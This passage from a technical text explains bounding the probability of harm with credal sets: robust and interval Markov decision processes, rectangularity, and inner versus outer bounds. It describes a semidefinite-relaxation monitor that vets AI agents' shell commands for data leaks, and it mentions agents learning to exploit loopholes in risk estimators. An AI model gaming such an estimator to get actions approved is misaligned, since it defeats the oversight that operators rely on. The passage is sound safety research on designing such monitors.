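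Discussion can also narrow the range without adding any evidence. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) describes a model in which each person repeatedly replaces their opinion with a weighted average of everyone's. Suppose two engineers start at 0.0002 and 0.004 and examine no more sensors. In each round, they give their own figure a weight of 0.8 and the other's 0.2. After five rounds they are at about 0.0020 and 0.0022, so the hull's upper probability has almost halved.

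The panel that Parry and colleagues surveyed also converged. Three months later, 65 of the 77 members answered again after seeing the trial's results and each other's forecasts, and the range of their outbreak forecasts was notably narrower. The trial's results were new evidence, but the survey does not separate their effect from the effect of seeing other members' forecasts. A verifier can guard against experts simply deferring to each other by asking for reasons with each revision, and by keeping the original figure of anyone who moved only because others disagreed.

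Agreement is even weaker evidence when the members of a panel share their sources. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) reviews studies that use language models in place of experts. Models trained on similar text may agree because they make the same mistakes, and the hull of their answers would then be too narrow no matter how many models took part.

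## Bounding harm over many steps

Experts and data often give a range for the probability of harm in one step, but a system in use takes many steps. Suppose the dosing controller adjusts the chlorine once an hour and, whatever has happened so far, the next adjustment causes harm with a probability between 0.001 and 0.003. The probability of at least one harm in n adjustments is then between 1 − 0.999ⁿ and 1 − 0.997ⁿ:

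| Adjustments | Lower probability of harm | Upper probability of harm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 0.26 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.95 |

If a run consists of 100 adjustments, the plant's limit of 0.001 per run leaves only about 0.00001 for each.

The condition "whatever has happened so far" affects the bound. If 0.003 is only the overall probability of harm at each adjustment, and the engineers know nothing about how the adjustments depend on one another, the Fréchet upper bound for "or" is 0.3 over 100 adjustments.

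The table also treats every adjustment alike. In a real plant, the risk depends on the equipment's condition, which the controller's actions can change.

### Markov decision processes

The standard model for this situation is a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, a set of actions, and, for each state s and action a, a probability distribution over the next state. That distribution doesn't depend on earlier states or actions. A *policy* π assigns an action to each state. Most MDPs also include rewards, but a verifier that checks a fixed policy needs only a set B of harmful states and the probability of reaching it.

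*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) surveys Markov decision processes (MDPs) with uncertain transition probabilities. In a *robust* MDP, each pair of state s and action a has a set of distributions 𝒫(s, a), much like the world model of Dalrymple and colleagues. An *interval* MDP is a robust MDP that specifies each set by a lower and an upper limit on every transition probability.

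Grand-Clément (2026), in lecture notes also called *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, traces the idea back to at least 1973. Robert Givan, Sonia Leach and Thomas Dean studied the interval version in 2000 under the name "bounded-parameter" MDPs. Iyengar (2005) and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) extended dynamic programming, which solves a problem backwards from its last step, to sets of transition distributions.

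### Working backwards

Let Vₙ(s) be the upper probability of reaching B within n steps from state s. With no steps left, V₀(s) is 1 if s is harmful and 0 otherwise. With n + 1 steps left, the system first moves to some state s′, from which the upper probability of harm is Vₙ(s′). The worst first step is therefore the distribution that gives these values the highest average:

$$V_{n+1}(s)=\max_{p\in\mathcal{P}(s,\pi(s))}\;\sum_{s'}p(s')\,V_n(s')\qquad\text{for } s\notin B,$$

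while Vₙ(s) stays at 1 for every harmful state.

For intervals, finding the maximum only requires sorting the possible next states by Vₙ, from highest to lowest. Each state first receives its lower limit. The remaining probability then goes to the states in sorted order, filling each one to its upper limit before going on to the next. This gives the maximum because moving probability from a higher-valued state to a lower-valued one can only reduce the average.

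Say the plant's sensor either reads true or has started to drift, and the engineers have these limits for each adjustment:

| Current state | Harm | Drifting next | True next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads true | 0.001 to 0.003 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.94 to 0.99 |
| Drifting | 0.01 to 0.04 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.5 to 0.8 |

With one step left, the upper probabilities of harm are 0.003 from "true" and 0.04 from "drifting". With two steps left, the order is harm (1), drifting (0.04), true (0.003). Starting from "true", the lower limits use up 0.951 of the probability and leave 0.049. Harm takes 0.002 of that, drifting takes 0.04 and "true" gets the last 0.007. Hence

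$$V_2(\text{true})=0.003\times 1+0.05\times 0.04+0.947\times 0.003\approx 0.0078.$$

After 100 steps the upper probability is about 0.44, compared with 0.26 when the sensor could not drift. Sorting in the opposite order gives the lower probability, about 0.105.

The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. A model with a million states, ten possible next states for each and a horizon of 100 steps takes about a billion multiplications, plus the sorting.

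For a system with no planned end date, an upper probability of eventual harm may be useless. In the first example, harm is certain to happen eventually under every model, so the upper probability is 1. The engineers can still bound the expected wait between 333 and 1,000 adjustments. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) proves that the longest expected wait is finite exactly when the lower probability of ever reaching the event is 1.

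### Rectangularity

The recursion uses the worst distribution separately in every state and at every step, so its result is exact only if the credal set allows all those choices together. Iyengar named this property *rectangularity*. A rectangular set is a product of separate sets, one for each state and action, just as a rectangle contains every combination of a horizontal and a vertical position. People often describe the distributions as chosen by an opponent called "nature". Under rectangularity, nature's choice for one state and action never restricts its choice for another. Grand-Clément shows that bounding the harm of a fixed policy then amounts to solving an ordinary MDP in which nature is the decision-maker and the distributions are its actions.

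Suppose a delivery robot causes harm only if it turns left at one junction and then right at the next. It turns left with probability θ and right with probability 1 − θ, and θ is somewhere between 0.2 and 0.8. If θ is the same at both junctions, the probability of harm is θ(1 − θ), which is at most 0.25. If θ may differ between the junctions, nature can choose 0.8 at the first and 0.2 at the second, and the upper probability is

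$$0.8\times(1-0.2)=0.64.$$

The recursion returns 0.64 in both cases because it cannot represent that the two junctions share an unknown. In the shared case, 0.64 is a safe bound but more than two and a half times too high. Trying only the two ends of the range would be worse. With a shared θ, both 0.2 and 0.8 give 0.16, which is below the true maximum of 0.25 at θ = 0.5.

Sharing an unknown across steps makes no difference if the same value is worst at every step. *Imprecise Probabilistic Programming, Precisely* (Liell-Cock and Staton, 2026) gives the example of a robot that must make two moves, each with a success probability between 0.6 and 0.9. The lower probability that it arrives is 0.36, and would be the same if both moves shared one success rate. The hourly adjustments are similar, since 0.003 is the worst value every time. The excess appears when an unknown makes harm more likely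 in one state and less likely in another.

A weaker condition, *s-rectangularity*, keeps the states separate but lets the actions within a state share an unknown. This matters for policies that choose actions at random. Liell-Cock and Staton describe a program with the same structure. A fair coin selects one of two branches. Each branch scores 0 with an unknown probability, and otherwise the first scores 10 and the second scores −10. If both branches share the unknown, the expected score is exactly 0. A quick approximation that treats the branches separately gives a range from −5 to 5.

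Rectangularity also raises the question of whether nature can choose a different distribution when the system returns to a state, as the adversary can in Kosoy's robust bandits. *Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (Krak, T'Joens and De Bock, 2019) proves that the upper probability of ever reaching a set of states is the same whether nature fixes its choices at the start or makes new ones at every step. Over a fixed number of steps, however, new choices can raise the bound, because the worst distribution may depend on how many steps are left.

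### What happens without it

The obvious remedy is to compute the exact upper probability over the set with the shared unknown, but this can be computationally hard. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013), in a paper also titled *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, found that computing the worst case of a fixed policy takes polynomial time for convex sets with either kind of rectangularity, but is NP-hard for convex sets without rectangularity. Their results are for discounted rewards, in which later rewards count for less, as if the process might stop at random after any step.

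Grand-Clément gives a proof, adapted from Joel Goh and coauthors, that computing the worst case can be NP-hard when the set is not rectangular. In this illustration of it, the states are towns and the permitted transitions are one-way roads. The policy has nothing to decide and earns 1 whenever the traveller is in the home town. Nature sets the probabilities of taking each road, but the probabilities of the roads *into* each town must also add up to 1. This rule links the probabilities at different towns, so the set is not rectangular. Nature can reach the lowest conceivable total reward only by sending the traveller on a round trip through every town exactly once. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether such a trip exists, which is an NP-hard problem.

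The worst case is easier to compute for some non-rectangular sets. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that the general hardness result does not apply when a single limit on overall error, measured by an Lₚ norm, defines the set. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) reviews methods that find the exact worst case for more general sets but require a lot of computation.

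Even with rectangular sets, checking a policy is easier than finding one. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) proves that the exact worst case of a fixed policy can be computed in polynomial time when linear constraints define the set for each state and action. But a polynomial-time test for whether *some* policy reaches a required worst-case value would settle a long-open question about another class of games. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that if the policy must also satisfy separate constraints, such as a limit on a cost, deciding whether any policy qualifies is NP-hard. A verifier that only checks the controllers that engineers submit avoids both problems. *Dynamic Programming-Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) mentions that researchers have used the same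 kind of check to compare the worst-case costs of two existing guidelines for colorectal cancer screening.

### Intervals learned from data

Engineers can get the limits by counting how often each transition occurs. Suilen and colleagues describe using Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds how far an observed frequency is likely to be from the true probability. This can be good enough for common transitions but make the bound far too loose for rare ones. At 95 per cent confidence, the inequality's margin is the same as that of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov box, so 10,000 adjustments without harm again give an upper limit of 0.0136, compared with about 0.0003 from an exact confidence limit. Over 100 adjustments, the upper probability of harm is about 0.75 with the first limit and 0.03 with the second.

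All the intervals also have to hold at once. For 95 per cent confidence that 1,000 intervals all hold, the Hoeffding margin with 10,000 observations of each transition rises from 0.0136 to about 0.023.

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem instead build one confidence region for all the unknown probabilities together, and this region is often not rectangular. In a two-state example from *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the data limit a weighted sum of the errors in the two states, so a large error in one leaves less room for error in the other. A rectangular set containing this region must allow the largest error in both states at once.

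### Intervals from simplified models

Intervals also arise when engineers divide a continuous quantity, such as temperature, into a finite number of regions. The probability of moving from one region to another then depends on the exact starting point, and an interval covers the probabilities for all the starting points in the region.

These intervals can allow behaviour that the real system cannot produce. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (Gracia and Lahijanian, 2025) gives an example in which a random disturbance falls into one of five equally likely ranges. One of those ranges always sends the system to region 5 or region 6, so their combined probability is at least 1/5. But the lower limit for each region alone is zero, so the interval model allows a distribution that gives both regions zero. The paper's alternative, a *set-valued* MDP, assigns a probability of 1/5 to each group of regions that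 a disturbance range can reach, and nature chooses only within the group.

The difference can be large. *On the Optimality of Uncertain MDP Abstractions* (2026) compares the two models on a temperature controller that has to reach a target while avoiding unsafe temperatures. After eight rounds of dividing the regions more finely, the set-valued model had 1,280 states and an error bound within 2 per cent, while the interval model's bounds did not improve with refinement. Both models let nature choose separately for each state and action, so rectangularity did not cause the interval model's looser bounds. The intervals omitted information about which regions go together, as separate bounds on overdose and underdose do.

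Existing software covers the interval case best. The model checkers PRISM and Storm handle interval MDPs, and *IntervalMDP.jl* (2024) presents a tool that runs the recursion on graphics processors, with a worked example over 100 steps. For ordinary MDPs, *Effective Stochastic Automata Model Checking by Interval Abstraction* (2026) reports that model checkers now solve models with hundreds of millions of states on standard hardware. To use this capacity for systems with continuous random delays, the paper replaces each delay with an interval and lets the decision-maker choose a value within it, which gives a safe but looser bound.

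### Is the extra caution worth it?

*Lightning Does Not Strike Twice* (2012) objects that rectangular sets assume every parameter takes its worst value at once, which rarely happens. It proposes limiting how many states can depart from their normal values. Suppose the 100 adjustments pass through 100 different states, each with a normal harm probability of 0.001 and a worst value of 0.003. If at most ten states can depart from normal, the upper probability falls from 0.26 to about 0.11. Someone would have to justify the limit of ten, though, and a faulty batch of sensors could affect all 100 states together.

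The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes two other ways to relax the assumption. One, *k-rectangularity*, allows at most k deviations. The other, *r-rectangularity*, requires the factors behind the probabilities, rather than the probabilities themselves, to be independent.

The main reasons to accept the extra caution are practical, since the bound errs on the safe side and the recursion is fast. Grand-Clément argues that rectangularity is, in a certain sense, the weakest assumption that preserves the useful properties of dynamic programming, so there may be no general replacement that keeps the computation fast.

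Which side is right depends on what is unknown. The river's dirtiness can change from hour to hour, so a rectangular set describes it well. A fixed bias in the sensor is the same in every state, so treating it as many separate unknowns is a modeling mistake, though a safe one.

If there are only a few shared unknowns, the engineers can correct most of that mistake and keep the recursion by splitting the range of each unknown into pieces, as Ferson and colleagues recommend for repeated variables. They then run the recursion on every combination of pieces and take the highest result. For the robot at the two junctions, six pieces of width 0.1 lower the bound from 0.64 to 0.30, and sixty pieces of width 0.01 lower it to 0.255. The bound never falls below the true value of 0.25, because the recursion gives a safe bound for each piece. But ten shared unknowns with six pieces each would take about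 60 million runs.

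## Computed estimates that understate the bound, and methods that cannot

Instead of doing 60 million runs, the engineers might try a few thousand combinations at random and report the highest result, but they would lose the guarantee. An estimate from only some members of a credal set, called an *inner approximation*, may be lower than the true upper probability but never higher, because the maximum over part of the set cannot exceed the maximum over all of it. An underestimate is unsafe when the number is meant to limit harm. An *outer bound* is a computed number that is guaranteed to be at least the true upper probability.

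### Fifty small unknowns

Suppose the probability of harm is the mean of 50 parameters, each of which may lie anywhere between 0 and 0.02. The upper probability is 0.02, with every parameter at its highest value. Engineers who miss this might draw 1,000 sets of values uniformly at random and keep the highest mean. The draws centre on 0.01, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{0.02}{\sqrt{12}\,\sqrt{50}}\approx 0.00082.$$

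The largest of 1,000 such draws is usually about 0.0126, a little over three standard deviations above the centre. With a limit of 0.015, the engineers would approve a system that should fail.

Taking more draws hardly helps, because it would take about 10 billion on average to find one above 0.015. If the engineers draw only extreme values, 0 or 0.02, for each parameter, the largest of 1,000 draws is typically 0.0144, which still passes. The problem gets worse when the set has more dimensions. With 500 parameters, the largest of 1,000 uniform draws is only about 0.0108.

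From the 1,000 draws, the engineers can be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.3 per cent of the set, by volume, gives a probability above 0.015. But the upper probability could still be higher than 0.015, because it depends on the worst model in the set, even if models that bad make up a tiny share of the volume.

Random draws are safer if there are few unknowns and the engineers know how fast the probability of harm can change. For the delivery robot at two junctions, that probability is θ(1 − θ), with θ between 0.2 and 0.8, and its slope never exceeds 0.6. If the engineers try θ at steps of 0.01, every possible value is within 0.005 of one they tried, so the highest result is too low by at most 0.003. Adding 0.003 to that result gives an outer bound of 0.253, while the true value is 0.25.

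### Simulation noise

Engineers often can't calculate the probability of harm even for one model in the set, so they have to simulate it. Troffaes (2018), in *Imprecise Monte Carlo simulation and iterative importance sampling*, warns that drawing distributions from the set and simulating each one is inefficient for large sets and generally not conservative, meaning the estimate can understate the upper probability.

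Simulation noise has the opposite effect and tends to raise the estimate. Suppose all 1,000 members of the set give harm a probability of 0.01, and the engineers simulate 10,000 runs under each. The highest of the 1,000 estimates will be about 0.0133, because it comes from the simulation in which harm happened to occur most often. Decadt, de Cooman and De Bock (*Monte Carlo Estimation for Imprecise Probabilities*, 2019) prove that if the search covers the whole set using one shared sample, the estimated upper expectation is too high on average, by an amount that shrinks as the sample grows. They also give an example in which the estimate never converges to the correct value.

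A method whose estimates are too high on average can still produce one that is too low. Even with a single distribution, if harm has a probability of 0.0001, 1,000 simulated runs have a 90 per cent chance of containing no harm, which makes the estimate zero.

Troffaes proposes a check that uses pairs of samples. The engineers find the worst member on one sample and note its estimated probability, then estimate the same member's probability on a fresh sample. On average, the first estimate is too high, and the second is too low because the member they found may not be the worst. Repeating this many times gives an approximate confidence interval for the true upper probability. The method works well for events that are common in the simulations, but if no sample contains any harm, every estimate is zero and the interval contains only zero.

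*Importance sampling* can help with that. The engineers simulate from a distribution under which harm is common, then weight each result by the ratio of its probability under the model they are studying to its probability under the sampling distribution. If the two distributions differ too much, a few results carry nearly all the weight. Troffaes therefore moves the sampling distribution towards the worst model found so far and repeats the search.

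### Ensembles of neural networks

Machine-learning researchers often build a credal set by training several networks on the same data and taking the convex hull of their predictions. The bound is then the highest probability of harm that any of the networks gives. This bound can be too low, because training fits each network to the data but does not search for the most dangerous predictions the data still allow. For example, five networks trained on logs in which the sensor never failed may all give the same low probability of harm.

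*Optimal Conformal Prediction under Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) treats such a hull as a credal set of unknown validity and uses separate data to calibrate it. Another option is a box, which keeps only the range of probabilities that the networks give to each outcome. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) finds that the box takes less computation than the hull when there are many networks. The box contains the hull, but both give any single outcome the same upper probability, so using the box doesn't raise the bound on a harmful outcome whose probability every network underestimates.

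*A calibration test for evaluating set-based epistemic uncertainty representations* (2025) offers a statistical test of whether some mixture of an ensemble's networks, with weights that may vary by input, is calibrated. A predictor is calibrated if its predicted rates match the observed rates among cases that get the same prediction. An ensemble that fails the test is a poor basis for a bound, but passing is not enough. A predictor that gives every action the average rate of harm is perfectly calibrated, yet it would give a low figure for a rare action that causes harm half the time.

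### Searching for the worst member

A gradient search repeatedly changes the parameters in the direction that raises the probability of harm fastest. In the 50-parameter example it goes straight to 0.02, because raising any parameter always raises the mean. It can fail when unknowns multiply each other. Suppose the probability of harm is

$$0.004\,ab+0.003\,(1-a)(1-b),$$

where a and b can each be anything from 0 to 1. The maximum is 0.004, at a = b = 1. A search that starts at a = b = 0.3 climbs to a = b = 0 instead and reports 0.003. Starting again from other random points would probably correct this, but with many unknowns the right starting points may be very rare.

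Liell-Cock and Staton provide an exact method and a gradient search for programs that mix ordinary coin flips with flips of unknown bias. The probability of an outcome is linear in each unknown bias when the others are fixed, so the maximum is always reached with every unknown bias at 0 or 1. The exact method tries all 2ᵏ combinations for k unknown biases. The general problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, so the running time probably has to grow exponentially in the worst case. The gradient search starts every bias at 0.5 and takes a fixed number of steps.

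One comparison of the methods used an urn with N colours. One colour has a known probability of 1/N, and a chain of N − 2 coins with unknown biases divides the rest. The last colour comes up only if none of the coins picks an earlier one. The gradient search stayed accurate up to nine colours. It probably had trouble after that because the function it maximizes becomes almost flat at the starting point. With 15 colours, the upper probability of the last colour is about 0.93, but its probability at the starting point is about 0.0001, and changing one coin's bias barely affects it. The exact method needs only 8,192 evaluations at that size, so there is little reason to use anything else. With 50 unknown biases, it would need about 10¹⁵.

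The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues also requires a search for the theory that gives the highest probability of harm among those plausible enough to keep. They suggest training a neural network to propose such theories, but list doing this efficiently as an open problem. Their theorem covers the true maximum, but if the network misses the worst theory, the estimate will be lower than that. They also ask how to stop the agent from learning to exploit loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent rewarded for approved actions will tend to find actions whose risk the network underestimates, so the network's accuracy on ordinary actions is a poor guide to its accuracy on the ones the agent proposes.

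One response is to add a safety margin. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) describes a guardrail that withholds a prediction if issuing it would raise the estimated log-odds of harm by at least a set amount, chosen conservatively to allow for estimation error. A margin works if whoever sets it knows how large the error can be. In the example, the estimate is too low by a factor of 1.6 with 50 parameters and 1.85 with 500, but nobody could tell this from the draws alone.

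### Bounds that err on the high side

The dual weights described earlier give an outer bound even if the solver stops early. *Interval propagation* also gives an outer bound, by carrying a lower and an upper limit for each quantity through the calculation. For the 50 parameters, it adds up the ranges, divides by 50 and gets 0 to 0.02 in one pass.

That answer is exact because each parameter appears only once. In Liell-Cock and Staton's version, an unknown coin's probabilities of landing heads and tails each range from 0 to 1, but the calculation doesn't require them to add up to 1. If heads leads to harm with probability 0.004 and tails with probability 0.003, the computed upper bound is 0.007, although the true one is 0.004. Liell-Cock and Staton recommend the method as a quick screen before slower ones.

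Researchers have tested such methods on *credal networks*, diagrams in which arrows show which variables influence which and each variable has a set of distributions. Exact bounds are NP-hard to compute even for *polytrees*, where at most one path connects any two variables. *Inference in Polytrees with Sets of Probabilities* (2012) uses *branch and bound*, which splits the set into pieces, computes an outer bound for each and discards any piece whose bound is below the value for the worst member found so far. *Lower Bound Bayesian Networks* (2012) computes only outer approximations, arguing that no others permit prudent decisions based on approximate figures.

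Inner approximations can still justify refusing an action, because a single model in the set that gives harm a probability above the limit proves that the upper probability is also above it. A verifier can run both kinds of method, approving an action if the outer bound is within the limit and refusing it if the inner search finds a model over the limit. If neither happens, the verifier needs a tighter calculation.

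### A monitor for AI agents

Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a *convex relaxation*, which maximises over a larger set that is easier to search. Their monitor checks each command an AI agent proposes before it runs, for example to stop the agent sending confidential data outside a company. Detectors of such data can make mistakes, so an engineer sets lower and upper limits on the probability of each uncertain fact. For example, if a redaction tool has not failed in 1,000 trials, the 95 per cent upper limit on its failure rate is about 0.003.

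Simpler monitors round the probability of each fact to 0 or 1. Suppose one message has a 0.45 probability of mentioning a confidential client and another has a 0.25 probability. A monitor that rounds at 0.5 treats both as harmless. But the probability that at least one mentions the client could be as high as 0.70, and would be 0.59 if the two were independent.

The paper's main example is an agent that redacts file *a*, merges it with file *b*, copies the result and emails it to a supplier. File *a* is sensitive with probability 0.9, *b* with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. The email leaks data if *b* is sensitive, or if *a* is sensitive and the redaction fails. The exact upper probability comes from a linear program with one unknown, μ(x), for every combination x of true and false facts:

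$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise}\quad & \textstyle\sum_{x:\,\text{leak}}\mu(x)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \mu(x)=0 \text{ if } x \text{ breaks a rule},\\
& \ell_v\le \textstyle\sum_x \mu(x)\,x_v\le u_v \text{ for each uncertain fact } v,\\
& \textstyle\sum_x\mu(x)=1,\quad \mu(x)\ge 0.
\end{aligned}
$$

Here x_v is 1 if fact v is true and 0 otherwise, and ℓ_v and u_v are the engineer's limits. The program does not restrict how the facts depend on one another. Its answer is 0.300, which the Fréchet bounds also give. Assuming independence gives 0.272, so a monitor that blocks at 0.30 would let the email through.

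Like the linear programs described earlier, this one doubles in size with each added fact. The relaxation keeps only the probability of each fact and of each pair of facts, in a matrix

$$M=E\left[\begin{pmatrix}1\\x\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\x\end{pmatrix}^{\!\top}\right].$$

For thirty facts, the matrix has 496 different entries. Any rule can be broken into steps with at most two inputs, so these entries are enough to express the logic. If w is "u and v", its probability is the entry for the pair u, v. If w is "u or v", its probability is the probability of u plus the probability of v, minus that entry. The matrix must also be *positive semidefinite*, meaning that cᵀMc is at least zero for every list of weights c. Every real distribution meets this condition, because cᵀMc is then the average of a square. Maximising a linear quantity under these constraints is a *semidefinite program*,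 which standard software solves in polynomial time.

The relaxed bound is sound because every distribution that satisfies the exact program produces a matrix that satisfies the relaxed one, with the same probability of a leak, so the relaxed maximum can't be lower. It can be higher, because some permitted matrices do not come from any distribution. The constraints printed in the paper would give a bound of about 0.50 for the email, because they allow the probability of a pair to be negative or to exceed the probability of either fact. Ruling out both restores 0.300 and keeps the bound sound, because every real distribution satisfies the added constraints.

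Solko-Breslin and colleagues tested the monitor on 197 sequences of shell commands from a benchmark called Intercode-NL2Bash. An action counted as dangerous if the exact linear program put its upper probability above the limit. With a limit of 0.5, the results were:

| Method | Dangerous actions that it blocked | Blocked actions that were dangerous | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semidefinite relaxation | 100% | 100% | 0.22 s |
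| Praline, an earlier sound solver | 100% | 97.9% | 1.0 s |
| Simulation assuming independence | 70.2% | 100% | not reported |
| Rounding each fact to true or false | 70.2% | 100% | not reported |

Praline blocked some safe actions because it fell back on looser bounds when it reached a 15-second time limit. On ATBench, a set of 377 agent runs, the relaxation averaged 0.30 seconds and Praline averaged 7.2. The relaxation also blocked every dangerous action there, but 1.7 per cent of the actions it blocked were safe with a limit of 0.8. On six harder tasks about leaks in cryptographic software, neither method made an error, but the relaxation took 1.9 seconds and Praline took 0.33.

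Assuming independence can also overstate the risk. When the researchers specified that all input files were positively correlated, sensitive files tended to occur together, which made it less likely that at least one file was sensitive. With a limit of 0.2, only 61 per cent of the actions that the simulation blocked were then dangerous, compared with 98 per cent for the relaxation, which could take the correlation into account.

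These figures measure agreement with the exact upper probability, not leaks prevented. The researchers generated the probabilities for the two agent benchmarks at random, and left out agent tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules because the exact program could not handle them. The guarantee also assumes that an attacker cannot make the detector or the redaction tool fail more often than they did in testing.

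### Levels of verification

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 by the strength of their guarantees. They have in mind searches over a system's possible inputs, but the scale also fits searches over a credal set:

| Level | What the verifier provides | Example for a credal set |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No quantitative guarantee | An informal opinion |
| 1–3 | Tests, which may be ad hoc, standardised or randomised | An ensemble, or 1,000 random draws |
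| 4–5 | An automated search for failures | Gradient search, or a learned search for a cautious theory |
| 6–7 | A search that would cover everything if it ran forever | Gradient search with endless random restarts |
| 8 | The same, with a formula for what remains uncovered | A grid and a known limit on the slope |
| 9 | A sound bound on the probability of failure | Interval propagation or the semidefinite relaxation |
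| 10 | A sound bound with a proof that people can read and check | A short list of dual weights |

They consider level 8 the minimum for a strong guarantee. For an upper probability, level 8 is enough only if the formula limits how bad the uncovered part can be, because the worst member could be in the less than 0.3 per cent of the set that remains uncovered.

### A missed danger or a blocked safe action

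A verifier whose figure is too low may approve a dangerous action, and nobody finds out until the harm occurs. If the figure is too high, the verifier may block a safe action, but the operators notice this at once and can often fix it with a tighter calculation. This difference is a strong reason to insist on outer bounds when the harm is severe and waiting has little downside.

Waiting can also cause harm. If the dosing controller is trying to correct a real shortage of chlorine, blocking it may let bacteria through, so the verifier should also bound the harm from doing nothing. Solko-Breslin and colleagues point out that a monitor could refer cases to a person when it can't compute them in time, but that people tire of these requests if they get too many. They may then approve a dangerous action without reading it.

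Better computation can't prevent every unnecessary block. If an agent merges 50 files, each sensitive with a probability of at most 0.02, and nothing is known about how they depend on one another, the upper probability that the result is sensitive is 1. This value is exact, so a more accurate method would not lower it.

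## When an honest set gives no useful bound

When the exact upper probability is 1, as it is for the 50 merged files, the engineers can lower it only by leaving models out of the set. Critics of credal sets expect this to happen often, because at least one of the models that engineers can't rule out will usually make harm likely. If the engineers drop some of those models to get a usable figure, the figure depends on the dropped models being false, which nobody has shown.

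### The share left open

Suppose the engineers trust a model p₀ but leave a share ε of their belief open to anything. This is ε-contamination again, applied to the whole world model instead of a prior over harm rates. The upper probability of harm is

$$\overline{P}(H)=\max_q\big[(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0(H)+\varepsilon\,q(H)\big]=(1-\varepsilon)\,p_0(H)+\varepsilon\;\ge\;\varepsilon,$$

because some q makes harm certain. A bound of 10⁻⁶ therefore requires at least 99.9999 per cent confidence in p₀, even if harm is impossible under p₀. The floor depends on q being unrestricted. If the engineers can show that harm has a probability of at most 0.01 even when p₀ is wrong, the open share adds only 0.01ε.

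Clean test runs need not lower the floor. They did lower the bound when the engineers contaminated a prior over harm rates, but every prior there assumed independent runs with a constant rate. Without that assumption, q can predict exactly the record that the engineers observed, followed by harm on the next run. If p₀ gave that record a probability of m, the upper probability of harm on the next run is

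$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,m\,p_0(H\mid\text{record})+\varepsilon}{(1-\varepsilon)\,m+\varepsilon}.$$

If p₀ gave a clean record a probability close to 1, m is close to 1 and the floor stays at about ε. If the record also includes details that p₀ could not predict, the bound gets worse. With twenty readings that were each equally likely to round up or down, m is about 10⁻⁶, and if ε is also 10⁻⁶, the upper probability is about 0.5. It is this high because the ε share of belief can go to any q, including one that happens to match all twenty roundings, which most people would dismiss.

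### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, reach a similar conclusion with ordinary probabilities. Say a safety argument puts the probability of a catastrophe at r. That figure holds only if the argument is sound. If the argument has a probability u of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a probability c in that case, its full probability is

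$$(1-u)\,r+u\,c.$$

Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. If the argument is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall probability of catastrophe is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. A verifier that could not defend the estimate for the flawed case would have to assume that catastrophe is certain in that case, and its upper probability would be about one in a thousand.

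Serious flaws in scientific work are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model in which 0.1 to 1 per cent of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. They also examine a safety analysis that put the risk of the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider destroying the Earth below 2×10⁻⁹ per year. The analysis has about 30 steps, so an error rate of only 10⁻⁴ per step would give it a 0.3 per cent chance of being wrong.

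That analysis had a flaw. It treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, even though nobody would be around to observe the Earth if it had not survived. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound, 10⁻¹² per year, was lower than the original. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, but the people who relied on this one for those five years had no way of knowing whether its conclusion was true.

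According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider. Nobody can be that sure of an argument, so the figure is hardly better than 10⁻¹⁰ for a verifier.

A second argument can help. According to the collider's safety case, any black holes would decay at once, stable ones would need an unlikely combination of properties to be dangerous, and if black holes with those properties existed, certain dense stars would not have lasted as long as they have. But as with the plant's two safeguards, the gain depends on the arguments failing independently, and two arguments that use the same physical theory may be wrong for the same reason.

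### Belief inertia

Wide sets can also fail to learn. Rinard (2013), in *Against Radical Credal Imprecision*, describes an urn in which either all the marbles are green or exactly one tenth are. Someone with no idea which is true starts with every probability from 0 to 1 for "all green". If a prior gives "all green" a probability of p, then after n green draws, with each marble put back, its posterior is

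$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)\,10^{-n}}.$$

For any n, a prior with p = 10⁻²ⁿ gives a posterior of only about 10⁻ⁿ, so the range remains 0 to 1 even after four billion green marbles. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

The result assumes that the set contains every prior strictly between 0 and 1, that Bayes' rule updates each one, and that the evidence is possible under both hypotheses. A single red marble would rule out "all green" and reduce the range to zero.

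In *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, Vallinder argues that the problem affects almost everything we believe. If a rational person's set must include every distribution the evidence doesn't exclude, and evidence excludes very little, the range of probabilities stays at 0 to 1 for any claim the evidence doesn't logically settle. Joyce accepts inertia for a coin of unknown bias, because someone who knows nothing about the coin also doesn't know how to learn from its tosses. Vallinder finds that reasonable for one strange coin but not for nearly every belief.

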